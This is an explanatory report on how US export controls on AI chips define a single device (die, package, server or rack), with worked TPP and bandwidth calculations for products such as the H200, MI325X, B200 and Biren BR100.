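# What Counts as One Chip: Defining the Device in Limits on AI Processor Performance and Bandwidth

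## From die to data centre: what could be called one chip

Limits on AI chips cap how many calculations a single AI processor may perform each second, or how fast it may exchange data with other hardware. The best-known examples are US export controls, which are written and enforced by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department. They began in October 2022 with BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) opened a path for some sales to China of chips that score below 21,000 on a measure of computing power and exchange data with memory at less than 6,500 gigabytes per second (GB/s). There are also proposals for fixed limits, which a manufacturer would build into the hardware and nobody could raise later.

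Every such limit applies to one device, meaning the unit that the limit covers. Hardware designers have wide freedom over what goes inside that unit. They can put several pieces of silicon in one housing, or join dozens of housings so tightly that they work almost as one processor. Each step turns traffic between devices into traffic inside one device. The effect of a limit therefore depends on the device boundary, which is the definition of which parts and links are inside the device.

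### The levels

The smallest candidate is the die. A factory prints many copies of a circuit on a wafer, a disc of silicon usually 300 mm across, and then cuts the wafer up; each piece is a die. (The US company Cerebras leaves out most of the cutting and sells a nearly whole wafer as one processor.)

The next level up is the package, the sealed component that holds one or more dies and mounts on a circuit board. A "chip" that someone holds in their hand is normally a package. A chiplet is a die designed to work with other dies in the same package.

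NVIDIA's Blackwell, a graphics processing unit (GPU) for data centres, has two very large GPU dies and eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in one package, according to a teardown, TechInsights' *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 High Performance Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* (2025). In the later Blackwell Ultra, each stack contains twelve memory dies, so the package holds 96 memory dies in addition to the two GPU dies. NVIDIA's *Inside NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra* nevertheless gives the number of dies per GPU as two.

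Packages sit together on boards inside servers. *NVIDIA Blackwell Platform* (Tirumala and Wong, 2024), a presentation to chip designers, describes a module with one central processing unit (CPU) and two Blackwell GPUs. Two of these modules make a compute tray, which is a server with four GPUs, while other servers hold eight.

The next level above the server is the scale-up domain, a group of packages joined by a network so fast that they work almost as one processor. NVIDIA's NVL72 rack joins 72 GPUs this way, using a network called NVLink. Racks in turn fill a data centre. NVIDIA bases its specifications for a 100-megawatt site on 40,000 GPUs of the Rubin generation, the successor to Blackwell, which would fill more than 550 racks of 72.

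Manufacturers' terms give a regulator little help in choosing among these levels. Tirumala and Wong's slides describe Blackwell as two GPUs "merged into one", so "GPU" can mean either a die or a package. They use "superchip" both for the Blackwell package and for the module that carries two such packages and a CPU, and they call the whole rack a "new unit of compute". NVIDIA counts 12 chips in one Rubin GPU, 30 in a superchip and 1,296 in a rack, according to figures reproduced in Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Achieves 40 Million Times More Compute in 10 Years*. The count of 12 must treat a whole memory stack as one chip, since the GPU has eight stacks.

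### Why makers join dies

A lithography machine prints a circuit by projecting light from a patterned mask, the reticle, onto one rectangle of the wafer at a time. An ordinary die has to fit inside that rectangle. On ASML's *TWINSCAN NXE:3600D*, a machine for advanced chips, the largest rectangle is 26 mm by 33 mm, or 858 mm². NVIDIA's biggest dies have been close to this reticle limit for years. Tirumala and Wong give single-die areas of 815 mm² for the Volta generation, 826 mm² for Ampere and 814 mm² for Hopper. Blackwell has more than 1,600 mm² of silicon, which required two dies.

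Designers add a second die when the first cannot grow. NVIDIA made its die as large as the reticle allowed before adding another. According to Tirumala and Wong, this is because communication within a die has the highest density, the shortest delay and the best energy efficiency.

The reticle limit depends on the lithography machine. Newer machines print finer detail but, according to ASML's *TWINSCAN EXE* page, expose a field half the size, which works out at about 429 mm². A large processor made on those machines would need more dies for the same area. All About Industries' *Larger Masks Are Expected to Pave the Way for High-NA EUV* describes work by ASML and several chipmakers on larger masks that would bring the maximum back to roughly 800 mm². So a change in factory equipment can change the number of dies in a processor without changing what the processor can do.

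Cost is the other reason. Wafers have scattered defects, and a defect can ruin the die it lands on. Loh and Swaminathan (2023), in *The Next Era for Chiplet Innovation*, two engineers at the chipmaker AMD, give the textbook formula for yield, the share of dies that work:

yield = 1 / (1 + defect density × die area)^N

The exponent N depends on the manufacturing process. Suppose N is 1 and there are 0.1 defects per square centimetre. A die of 8 cm², near the reticle limit, has a yield of 1/1.8, or 56%. A die of 2 cm² has a yield of 1/1.2, or 83%. The factory gets 56 working processors from silicon for 100 large dies. If it cuts the same silicon into 400 small dies, about 333 work, enough for 83 processors of four dies each.

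That gain depends on testing the dies before assembly. If the factory put four untested dies in each package, all four would work only 48% of the time (0.83 to the fourth power), which is worse than the single large die. Swaminathan (2022), in *The next frontier*, describes how AMD tests the chiplets on the wafer, selects the good ones, and can group the fastest into more expensive products. Loh and Swaminathan estimate that spreading the 32 cores of AMD's first EPYC server processor over four dies saved about 40% of the cost of a hypothetical single-die version.

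Splitting a design across several dies adds circuitry, because each die needs its own test circuits, power management and interfaces. Swaminathan notes that these interfaces are larger, slower and less efficient than wires on a die. How much slower they are depends on the packaging.

### How they join them

The cheapest method is to run wires through the package substrate, the small circuit board at the base of the package. These wires are coarse, and Loh and Swaminathan put the typical rate of such links at a few tens of GB/s. That is enough for some server processors but far too little for a processor that needs memory at hundreds or thousands of GB/s.

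A silicon interposer is a layer of silicon under the dies that connects them. Factories make its wiring with the same processes they use for a chip's wiring, so thousands of parallel connections fit in a small area. The interposer is expensive because it has to be large enough to lie under everything it connects. A silicon bridge is a cheaper variant, a small piece of silicon that covers only the edges where two dies meet. AMD's MI200 accelerator uses bridges to connect its compute dies to memory, and the Blackwell package in TechInsights' teardown also uses bridges.

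Manufacturers can also stack dies vertically. HBM works this way, with metal channels running through the layers and tiny solder bumps joining them. In hybrid bonding, the tightest form of stacking, the copper pads of two dies fuse directly, without solder. AMD used it to put extra cache, a small and very fast memory, on top of a processor die. According to Swaminathan, this tripled the cache and added only four clock cycles of delay, and the enlarged cache delivers more than 2,000 GB/s. With a connection this fast, the boundary between the dies has almost no effect on performance.

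Packages will keep growing. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures NVIDIA's dies, plans to make packages with about ten large compute dies and 20 stacks of HBM by 2028, according to the newsletter article *Chips Getting Bigger and Bigger*.

### How fast the links are

The table compares links at each level for Blackwell and Blackwell Ultra. All rates are in GB/s with both directions added, the convention BIS adopted for interconnect bandwidth in its January 2026 rule. Network equipment makers usually quote gigabits per second in one direction, so the last row required a conversion.

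| Level | Link | GB/s, both directions added | Maker's figure |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Package | Between the two GPU dies (NV-HBI) | 10,000 | 10 TB/s, both directions |
| Package | Between the GPU dies and HBM | 8,000 | 8 TB/s, one total for reads and writes |
| Board | Between a GPU and its CPU (NVLink-C2C) | 900 | 900 GB/s, both directions |
| Server | Between a GPU and other components (PCIe Gen 6, 16 lanes) | 256 | 256 GB/s, both directions |
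| Scale-up domain | Between one GPU and the other GPUs (NVLink 5) | 1,800 | 1.8 TB/s, both directions |
| Data centre | Network connection (ConnectX-8) | 200 | 800 Gb/s, direction not stated; taken as one direction |

The top figure, "10 TB/s bi-directional", could mean 10 TB/s in total or 10 TB/s each way. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture and B200/B100 Accelerators Announced* presumed a total, with 5 TB/s in each direction. Tirumala and Wong's slides support that reading. They describe each 100 GB/s NVLink connection as two lanes of 200 gigabits per second. Two such lanes carry 400 gigabits, or 50 gigabytes, per second, so the 100 GB/s must be the sum of both directions. NVIDIA calls the NVLink total "bidirectional", so it most likely means the same by the word for the link between the dies.

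On these figures, the two dies in a Blackwell package exchange data between five and six times as fast as the package does over NVLink, and 50 times as fast as it does over the data-centre network. But a link at a higher level is not always slower. NVLink connects GPUs across a whole rack, yet it is twice as fast as the link between a GPU and the CPU on its own board, and far faster than the links of a few tens of GB/s that connect dies through the substrate of some multi-die packages.

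The rates also rise with each generation. NVIDIA gives 3.6 TB/s of NVLink bandwidth for each Rubin GPU, double the Blackwell rate and over 14 times that of PCIe Gen 6. For the data-centre network, WWT's *Inside the NVIDIA Rubin Platform* gives 1.6 terabits per second per GPU. If that figure counts one direction, the total for both directions is 400 GB/s.

### Why a regulator would cap bandwidth

Large AI models do not fit in one processor's memory. A model with 1.8 trillion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, occupies 3,600 GB if each parameter takes 16 bits. A Blackwell Ultra GPU has 288 GB of memory, so holding the parameters takes at least 13 of them, and training needs memory for much more than the parameters.

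Developers therefore split the work across GPUs, and most ways of splitting it create traffic between them. In tensor parallelism, each GPU computes part of every layer, and the GPUs must combine their results before starting the next layer. In pipeline parallelism, each GPU holds different layers and passes its results to the next GPU. In data parallelism, copies of the model train on different examples, and the GPUs repeatedly pool the resulting corrections to keep the copies identical. Large training runs combine these methods, and GPUs are idle while they wait for data.

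How long processors wait for data from one another depends on the speed of the link between them. At the one-way rates used for the table, one gigabyte takes 0.2 milliseconds to cross from one Blackwell die to the other, 1.1 milliseconds over NVLink, about 8 over PCIe and 10 over the data-centre network. Developers can exchange data at every layer of a model within a rack, but doing so between racks may be too slow.

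A cap on computing power per chip leaves a gap, because the buyer can get more chips. A cap on bandwidth narrows that gap, since a thousand chips with slow links are a poor substitute for a smaller number with fast ones. BIS used interconnect bandwidth as a test for restricted chips in its first rule and dropped the test in 2023, as the National Law Review reported. A bandwidth cap can limit only traffic that crosses the device boundary, so it loses much of its effect where designers can move the heaviest traffic inside the device.

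### How US rules measure computing power

For computing power, US export rules use total processing performance, or TPP. The definition is in the control list entry for advanced computing chips, 3A090, as printed in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

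MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions. A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and AI models consist largely of such steps. The formula includes a factor of 2 because datasheets conventionally count the multiplication and the addition separately, so 2 × MacTOPS is usually the figure the maker advertises. The bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied, and including it puts different number formats on one scale. For example, 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both give a TPP of 4,800, where the strictest part of 3A090 begins.

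If a chip supports several formats, BIS uses the one with the highest TPP. It counts only dense calculations, so it excludes the higher speeds that makers often advertise for sparse processing, in which many AI chips can skip some of the zeros in suitable data.

NVIDIA's H200, a Hopper-generation GPU with a single processing die, makes a clean example. NVIDIA's specification sheet gives 3,958 trillion operations per second for 8-bit numbers, with sparsity. Dense speed is half of that, 1,979 trillion, and this number already equals 2 × MacTOPS. Hence:

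TPP = 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

At 16 bits, the dense speed halves and the bit length doubles, so the TPP is the same. At 64 bits, the H200 reaches 67 trillion operations per second, for a TPP of only 4,288. BIS disregards this figure because the other formats give higher values. The H200's TPP is therefore more than three times the 4,800 threshold but well below the 21,000 ceiling of the January 2026 rule.

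BIS adds up the TPP of all processing units "on the integrated circuit", so the total depends on where that circuit ends, which is as much a legal question as a physical one. The H200 has only one processing die, so counting by die or by package gives the same total. A package with two such dies has twice the TPP of either die. Eight H200s in one server, all joined by NVLink, have a combined TPP of 126,656, which is six times the ceiling, although each H200 is below it on its own. An inspector could identify the physical boundary of a die, a package, a server or a rack, so a limit "per chip" has to specify which of these it applies to.

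## What US export rules mean by an integrated circuit

Entry 3A090 on the US control list covers "integrated circuits", a term that could mean either the die or the package. The choice determines whether the B200, a Blackwell GPU with two processing dies, exceeds the January 2026 ceiling.

BIS has used the term in both senses, sometimes within one document. The evidence favours counting all the processing dies in a package together, but a seller who wanted to count them separately could cite some text in support.

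### The terms in the regulations

Part 772 of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) defines several kinds of integrated circuit. A monolithic integrated circuit, which is a die, consists of circuit elements formed in or on a single piece of semiconductor, "a so-called 'chip'" in the wording that The IT Law Wiki reproduces. The elements must also be inseparable and perform the function of a circuit.

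A multichip integrated circuit is two or more monolithic integrated circuits bonded to a common substrate. A hybrid integrated circuit joins circuits to one another or to other components. At least one of its parts has no casing of its own, and the hybrid is replaced as a unit because it cannot normally be taken apart. Part 772 also defines three-dimensional integrated circuits, whose dies or layers connect through vertical channels. Entry 3A001, an older and broader entry for electronics, lists all of these as types of integrated circuit.

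One integrated circuit can therefore contain others. A single Blackwell GPU die is a monolithic integrated circuit, the package that joins two such dies is a multichip integrated circuit, and either could be "the integrated circuit" in the TPP formula.

The definitions are more helpful for excluding larger units. Part 772 defines an "electronic assembly" as connected components that can be replaced as a unit and normally taken apart. A server board fits this definition because a technician can remove its parts, but a package with dies bonded inside it does not. The distinction between a hybrid circuit and an assembly therefore puts the outer limit of an integrated circuit at roughly the edge of the package.

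Entry 4A090 depends on this distinction. A computer, assembly or component falls under it if even one of the chips inside reaches the 3A090 limits, according to BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for "Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items"* (2023). A server's status depends on its most powerful chip. Eight H200s in a server bring it under 4A090 because each one is over the threshold by itself, and their combined TPP has no bearing on the matter. (An older measure in the EAR, Adjusted Peak Performance, does add up the processors in a computer.)

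In the October 2023 rule that rewrote 3A090, BIS (2023) described the two entries as controls on "the performance of a single chip". That wording excludes servers and racks but leaves open whether a chip is a die or a package. Engineers and buyers usually mean the package, but in Part 772 the word means a single piece of semiconductor.

BIS uses the term "integrated circuit" flexibly for memory. Its current definition of advanced memory circuits refers to the "monolithic die, package, or stack comprising the DRAM integrated circuit", so a memory circuit can be any of the three. BIS also classifies a stack of HBM, which contains several dies, as one item with its own entry in the control list, 3A090.c. According to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025), BIS considers that every HBM stack in production exceeds the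 limit in that entry.

For processors, the FAQ document supports both readings. BIS calls a chiplet "a tiny integrated circuit", which makes each die a circuit of its own. But to calculate performance density (TPP divided by die area), BIS adds up the areas of the relevant logic chiplets in the package. The ratio would make little sense if the area covered all of those chiplets and the TPP covered only one.

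### The January 2026 ceilings

Until January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviewed applications to sell controlled AI chips to China under a presumption of denial. It then began reviewing applications case by case for products with total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. Total DRAM bandwidth is the rate at which the integrated circuit exchanges data with its memory chips, whether they are inside the package, like HBM, or outside it.

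Staying below the ceilings does not guarantee a licence. The product must have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, and it must ship from the United States, because shipments from other countries still face a presumption of denial. The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay American orders, and an independent American laboratory must check a sample from every shipment. The exporter must also show that the total TPP of its exports of the product to China and Macau is at most half the total it has shipped to American customers. Counting by die or by package gives the same ratio.

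The performance and bandwidth limits both depend on what counts as one integrated circuit. The rule doesn't define "integrated circuit", so readers have to infer its meaning from the examples and notes that BIS included.

### The case for the package

BIS gives two examples of products that qualify, NVIDIA's H200 and AMD's MI325X. Only the MI325X bears on whether several dies can count as one integrated circuit, because it has eight processing dies and the H200 has one.

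1. BIS names the MI325X as a product with a TPP below 21,000.
2. AMD advertises 2,614.9 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second for the whole package. Multiplied by 8 bits, that is a TPP of 20,919.
3. The package total is therefore only 81 below the ceiling, a margin of 0.4%.
4. Each of the eight processing dies has a TPP of about 2,615, roughly an eighth of the ceiling.
5. If BIS had counted single dies, the highest figure among its examples would have been the H200's 15,832, and a ceiling of 16,000 would have admitted both products. A ceiling of 21,000 looks like a number that someone chose to fit the MI325X package.

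The naming of the MI325X proves nothing without the last step, because 2,615 is also below 21,000. The argument depends on the closeness of the fit. It is an inference about how BIS chose the number, and BIS could have had other reasons. The memory bandwidth limit of 6,500 GB/s is at least consistent with this inference, since AMD gives 6,000 GB/s for the MI325X package, a little below the limit, while the H200 has 4,800 GB/s.

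Other parts of the rule also fit the package better. BIS requires the exporter to report the number of units shipped, the peak power consumption and the "copackaged DRAM capacity". These figures describe a finished product, which is also what the laboratory checking the shipment will examine. BIS also summarises the policy as covering the H200 "and its equivalents, as well as less advanced chips". A reading that allowed a much more powerful product would conflict with that description.

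A rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued for chip factories a year earlier also supports this reading. In it, BIS warned that a customer could order a die and then have another company build it into "a packaged item that exceeds the performance thresholds" of 3A090. Packaging does not add processing units to a die, so it can take a product over a TPP threshold only by combining several dies, and only if BIS adds their TPPs together. For example, two dies with a TPP of 3,000 each are below 4,800, the level at which TPP alone brings a chip under 3A090.a, but a package containing both has a combined TPP of 6,000 and is covered.

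### The case for the die

The best evidence for counting each die separately is in the notes to the January 2026 rule. Besides setting the two ceilings, BIS asks exporters to report interconnect bandwidth, the rate at which a circuit exchanges data with anything outside it. The argument for separate counting starts from an exclusion in the definition of interconnect bandwidth.

1. Interconnect bandwidth leaves out bandwidth "to other ICs on the same package".
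2. The word "other" implies that the integrated circuit being measured shares its package with at least one more.
3. The integrated circuit is therefore something smaller than the package.
4. TPP covers the processing units "on the integrated circuit", so it covers the units on one die.

The argument is sound through the third step, and it rules out the simplest version of the package reading, in which the integrated circuit is everything inside the package. The definition of total DRAM bandwidth also rules it out, because BIS measures the bandwidth "between the IC and" its memory, including memory in the same package. If HBM were part of the integrated circuit, there would be no bandwidth between the two to measure.

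The fourth step does not follow, because something smaller than a package can still be larger than a die. The integrated circuit could be all the logic dies that work together as one processor, with the HBM stacks as the "other ICs" beside it. This reading keeps the package total for TPP, makes sense of the notes on memory, and matches the definition of a multichip integrated circuit. It also explains why BIS would name the MI325X.

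Counting the logic dies together is the better reading. If each die counted separately, the close fit between the MI325X and the ceiling would be a coincidence, and the warning about later packaging would be hard to explain. A seller could reply that BIS did not limit the phrase "other ICs" to memory and has itself called a chiplet an integrated circuit. That is a fair criticism of the drafting, and BIS could remove the doubt with one sentence in the technical note.

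### What the choice means for the B200

NVIDIA sells the B200 in more than one configuration. In its eight-GPU servers, the advertised dense speed is about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second for each GPU. In the GB200, the module that combines two of these GPUs with a CPU, it is about 5,000 trillion. The arithmetic is:

4,500 × 8 = 36,000 for the package, or 18,000 per die

5,000 × 8 = 40,000 for the package, or 20,000 per die

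The B200 also calculates with 4-bit numbers at twice the 8-bit speed, which gives the same TPP.

| Product | Processing dies | TPP, all dies | TPP, one die | DRAM bandwidth of the package (GB/s) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| NVIDIA H200 | 1 | 15,832 | 15,832 | 4,800 |
| AMD MI325X | 8 | 20,919 | 2,615 | 6,000 |
| NVIDIA B200 | 2 | 36,000–40,000 | 18,000–20,000 | 8,000 |
| Ceiling for case-by-case review | | 21,000 | 21,000 | 6,500 |

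The B200 has nearly twice the permitted TPP and also fails the memory test if its dies are counted together, but it passes the TPP test, even in the faster configuration, if they are counted separately. On the second reading, NVIDIA could sell a package of two eligible circuits with more than twice the TPP of the H200.

The memory test complicates this. Each B200 die connects directly to half of the HBM, which gives it 4,000 GB/s, well below the ceiling. But the two dies work as one GPU, and each can also reach the other's memory. Under another BIS note, all bandwidth between the circuit and DRAM counts toward total DRAM bandwidth, however the circuit reaches the memory, except bandwidth already counted as interconnect bandwidth.

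If each die is a separate integrated circuit, the neighbouring die is one of the "other ICs on the same package", so traffic to it is not interconnect bandwidth. Memory traffic that passes through the neighbouring die must then count as DRAM bandwidth. The link between the dies carries about 5,000 GB/s in each direction, enough for one die to read the half of the memory attached to the other at its full 4,000 GB/s. Each die would then have up to 8,000 GB/s of total DRAM bandwidth, the same as the whole package, and the B200 would fail after all.

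The seller would have to argue that only directly attached memory counts, which is hard to reconcile with BIS's wording. So under the die reading, the B200 would pass the TPP test but probably not meet every condition for a licence.

The die reading doesn't limit the TPP of a package, because a designer can add more dies. TSMC's plans for 2028 include packages with about ten large compute dies. At the B200's 20,000 per die, ten dies would have a combined TPP of 200,000, with each die still below 21,000. If each die's memory bandwidth were also below 6,500 GB/s, the product would be under both ceilings. It still could not use the January 2026 policy as written, because it was not on sale in the United States when the rule came out. Under a future rule with the same definitions and no such cut-off date, the ceilings would not exclude it.

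### The presumption for chip factories

A foundry, which manufactures chips to other companies' designs, often cannot tell how powerful the final product will be, because the customer may send the finished dies to a separate company for packaging. These packaging companies are called OSATs, for outsourced semiconductor assembly and test.

Before 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relied on warning signs. One required a foundry to investigate before shipping a product with high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors. But BIS concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also meet the 3A090 thresholds. A customer could keep a chip just below 50 billion transistors and misrepresent its performance. Even a foundry that did the packaging might learn little, because its contract could forbid it to analyse the design file, and performance is hard to judge from a design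 file.

BIS therefore shifted the burden of proof to exporters in January 2025. The new rule applies to logic circuits made with a 16/14-nanometre or more advanced process, or with non-planar transistors, which rise above the surface of the silicon. When a foundry or packaging company wants to export such a circuit, BIS presumes that the circuit falls under 3A090.a and was designed or marketed for data centres. The exporter must meet the requirements for such chips unless it rebuts the presumption in one of three ways.

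- The designer has approved or authorized status. BIS began with 33 approved designers, among them NVIDIA, AMD, Apple and Cerebras.
- The foundry packages the die itself, outside Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, and attests that the final packaged circuit has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- A packaging company on BIS's approved list does the packaging and attests to the same thing. The list began with 24 companies.

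The limit is higher for packages without HBM, at 35 billion transistors for exports in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. BIS chose measures that are easier to verify than performance. A foundry knows which process it used, and it can get the transistor count by asking the packaging company.

BIS estimates the number of transistors on each die by multiplying the number that the manufacturing process can fit in a square millimetre by the die's area. If a process fits 100 million per square millimetre, a die of 160 mm² counts as 16 billion transistors. A package with one such die is below the limit of 30 billion, while a package with two, at 32 billion, is above it. If it had no HBM, the two-die package would be below the limit that applies in 2027.

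Here BIS explicitly sets the limit for the whole package, which it calls the "final packaged IC". The presumption does not replace the TPP thresholds, but it shows that BIS treats a package with several dies as one integrated circuit when identifying AI chips.

### Why packaging mattered: the Ascend 910C

Huawei's Ascend 910C is an AI processor with two large processing dies in one package. Each closely resembles the single processing die of the earlier Ascend 910B. In October 2024, TechInsights took a 910B apart and found a die made by TSMC, although US rules barred TSMC from making such chips for Huawei. Press reports traced the die to an order from Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, which denied having any business with Huawei. BIS added Sophgo to its Entity List of organisations that face special export restrictions in the same week that it announced the foundry rule.

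Huawei rates the 910C at about 752 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second. Its TPP is therefore about 752 × 16 = 12,032 for the package, or 6,016 for each die. Both figures exceed the 4,800 threshold, so each die was powerful enough to be controlled before packaging. The 910C is therefore not an example of two unrestricted dies becoming one restricted chip.

It does show how much can happen after dies leave the foundry. The company that orders them may not be the company that uses them, and whoever does the packaging can double the product's performance by joining two. A foundry that sees only single dies has to trust its customer about who will use them and whether they will be joined. BIS asked for the transistor count of the final package and accepted it only from the foundry or a packaging company that BIS had vetted. This moved the check to a stage where someone can see how many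 dies the product contains.

### What changed in November 2026

A designer can still get around a per-package limit by dividing a large processor among several packages. In the example above, two packages with one 16-billion-transistor die each would both pass, but one package with both dies would not. The Korean trade newspaper *Electronic Times* described the concern that Chinese investors could set up front companies in Southeast Asia, split a design so that each part stayed below the transistor limit, and have Korean or Taiwanese foundries make the parts (이, 2026, *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*).

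BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule better known for its controls on the use of AI chips through foreign data centres, reduced the ways to rebut the presumption. The change, which took effect on 19 November, depends on where the designer is located or where its ultimate parent has its headquarters, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.

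According to 이, the affected designers are those with a location or parent headquarters in BIS country groups D:1, D:4 or D:5, which include China and Russia, or in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. Neither a foundry nor an approved packaging company can now use a transistor count to clear these designers' chips. The presumption can now be rebutted only if the designer has approved or authorized status.

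Designers with headquarters in Taiwan or certain partner countries can temporarily have authorized status if they give the foundry information to pass on to BIS. BIS planned to tighten this arrangement on 13 April 2026, but its *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to 31 December. After that, a designer will have the status for only 180 days from when it applies for approval.

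Companies with an ultimate parent in China cannot obtain either status. If such a company orders a small chip with 5 billion transistors on a 14-nanometre process, BIS will presume that it is a data-centre AI chip, and no count of the dies or transistors in the package can rebut that presumption. 이 reports that the designers who had relied on the transistor count were mainly small and medium-sized ones without approved status. Such designers outside the affected countries can still use it.

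## Bandwidth limits and links inside the package

When a regulator counts several dies as one device, a limit on computing power becomes stricter, because the dies' operations add up. A limit on bandwidth can become looser, because a link between two dies counts toward the bandwidth of each when they are separate devices, but not when it is internal to one device.

### Counting the links that cross the boundary

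A simple model shows the size of the effect. Each die is a point, and each link is a line labelled with its total rate in both directions, in GB/s. A device is a group of points with a boundary around it, and its interconnect bandwidth is the sum of the rates on the lines that cross that boundary.

Take two dies that each have 400 GB/s of links to the outside and a link of 10,000 GB/s to each other, about the rate inside a Blackwell package:

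Two devices: 400 + 10,000 = 10,400 GB/s each

One device: 400 + 400 = 800 GB/s

The hardware is the same in both cases. For any two devices A and B, the rule is:

bandwidth of A and B merged = bandwidth of A + bandwidth of B − 2 × link between A and B

The formula subtracts the link twice because each device's bandwidth includes it. For the two dies, this gives 10,400 + 10,400 − 20,000 = 800.

Widening the device boundary loosens a bandwidth limit only if the wider boundary encloses fast links. The merged device has less bandwidth than A alone whenever more than half of B's bandwidth goes to A, and in the example the share is 96%. If A and B had no link, merging them would add their bandwidths and make the limit stricter.

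The limit still applies to the package's outside links, which all the dies in the package have to share. Under a cap of 600 GB/s, a single die can use the full 600 GB/s, while ten dies would have 60 GB/s each. Whether this makes the larger package worse for training AI models depends on the traffic.

In data parallelism, a package of ten dies needs about as much outside bandwidth as a single die. Suppose each die trains its own copy of a model with 10 billion parameters, and the corrections take 16 bits per parameter, or 20 GB. In a common method of pooling corrections, each participant sends about twice that amount, 40 GB, and receives as much. A cap of 600 GB/s allows 300 GB/s in each direction, so the exchange takes about 0.13 seconds. Ten dies in one package can first add up their corrections over the internal links, so the package sends only one combined set, which again takes 40 GB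 and 0.13 seconds.

Tensor parallelism, in which dies share the work on every layer, gains a lot from fast links inside the package. Sending one gigabyte takes 3.3 milliseconds between packages at 300 GB/s, but 0.2 milliseconds between two dies at Blackwell's internal rate.

Other traffic is harder to combine. Mixture-of-experts models send each piece of text to a few of many specialised sub-networks, so each die sends different data to different destinations. Ten dies with 60 GB/s each would wait longer for sub-networks in other packages. A bandwidth cap therefore still has some effect on large packages, although developers can choose training methods that suit their hardware.

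### The 600 GB/s test of October 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security included a bandwidth test in the original version of 3A090. The entry covered integrated circuits that met both of these conditions:

- a transfer rate of 600 GB/s or more over all inputs and outputs, both directions added, to or from circuits "other than volatile memories"
- a computing score of 4,800 or more, on a forerunner of TPP

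Volatile memory loses its contents when the power is off. HBM is a type of DRAM, which is volatile, so traffic between a GPU and its HBM did not count toward the bandwidth limit, but traffic to other processors did.

The entry also covered chips "programmable to have" the rate, so a removable software lock would not take a chip below the threshold. BIS assumed the rate was the highest figure the manufacturer claimed in a manual or brochure.

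NVIDIA responded with two products for China that kept the AI computing power of existing GPUs but had slower links. The A800 has 400 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth, compared with 600 for the A100. The H800 also has 400, compared with 900 for the H100. The totals in the table include the PCIe connection to the rest of the server, which adds 64 GB/s for the A100 and A800 and 128 GB/s for the H100 and H800.

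| Product | Processing dies | Transfer rate of the package (GB/s) | Computing score | Met both conditions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| NVIDIA A100 | 1 | 664 | 4,992 | Yes |
| NVIDIA A800 | 1 | 464 | 4,992 | No |
| NVIDIA H100 | 1 | 1,028 | 15,832 | Yes |
| NVIDIA H800 | 1 | 528 | 15,832 | No |
| Biren BR100, first published figures | 2 | 640 | 16,384 | Yes |
| Biren BR100, revised bandwidth | 2 | 576 | 16,384 | No |

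The H800's computing power was more than three times the threshold, but its bandwidth was below 600 GB/s, so BIS did not restrict it. The rule covered only chips that met both conditions, so a designer could avoid it by staying below either threshold.

The slower links did constrain Chinese developers. One of them, DeepSeek, trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s and arranged the work to avoid tensor parallelism. V3 was still one of the strongest models of its time.

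### A test case with two dies

NVIDIA's four products each have one processing die, so counting the die or the package as the device made no difference to their transfer rates. That choice did affect the rate of Biren's BR100, a Chinese AI processor with two processing dies in one package.

Biren originally listed the BR100's transfer rate as 640 GB/s. The press compared archived versions of its website and found that the figure had changed to 576 GB/s after the October 2022 rule. The change mattered legally because BIS relied on manufacturers' published figures, but a BR100 that could be programmed to run at 640 GB/s would still have met the bandwidth condition.

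The revision also assumed that the device was the package. The two dies exchange data at 896 GB/s, according to Biren's presentation of the chip in 2022. If they share the outside links equally, the figures after the revision are:

Package as one device: 576 GB/s

Each die as a device: 576 / 2 + 896 = 1,184 GB/s

Each die has a computing score of about 8,192, half the package's, so it would have met both conditions by itself. BIS had exempted memory but not a second processor in the same package. If BIS had counted each die separately, Biren would have had to slow the link between the dies as well.

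Counting the whole package left a large gap, because the first version of 3A090 did not limit computing power for chips below 600 GB/s. A designer could have joined ten powerful dies in one package, kept the outside links at 599 GB/s, and sold the result without needing a licence under that entry.

Biren gained little from its revised figure. TSMC suspended production of Biren's chips in October 2022, according to press reports, and BIS added the company to its Entity List a year later.

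### Did BIS drop the test in 2023?

The October 2023 rule contradicts itself. Someone had asked BIS how to calculate the "aggregate bidirectional transfer rate" in 3A090, and BIS replied that it "retains this parameter in the revised ECCN 3A090" (an ECCN is an entry number on the control list). But the revised entry, printed later in the same document, has no transfer rate.

The revised 3A090, which is now law, has no transfer-rate test. Both of its paragraphs rely on TPP and performance density. BIS also rewrote the technical notes, replacing one that explained which transfer rate to use with one that covers only computing speed.

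BIS did describe the change correctly in the press release it issued with the rule. *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023) lists the removal of interconnect bandwidth as one of the main changes. The law firm Baker McKenzie read the new entry the same way.

The reply was probably left over from an earlier draft. The rule had at least one other leftover, references to a "Note 4 to 3A090" that remained after the Bureau of Industry and Security deleted the note during drafting. The bureau corrected them in April 2024.

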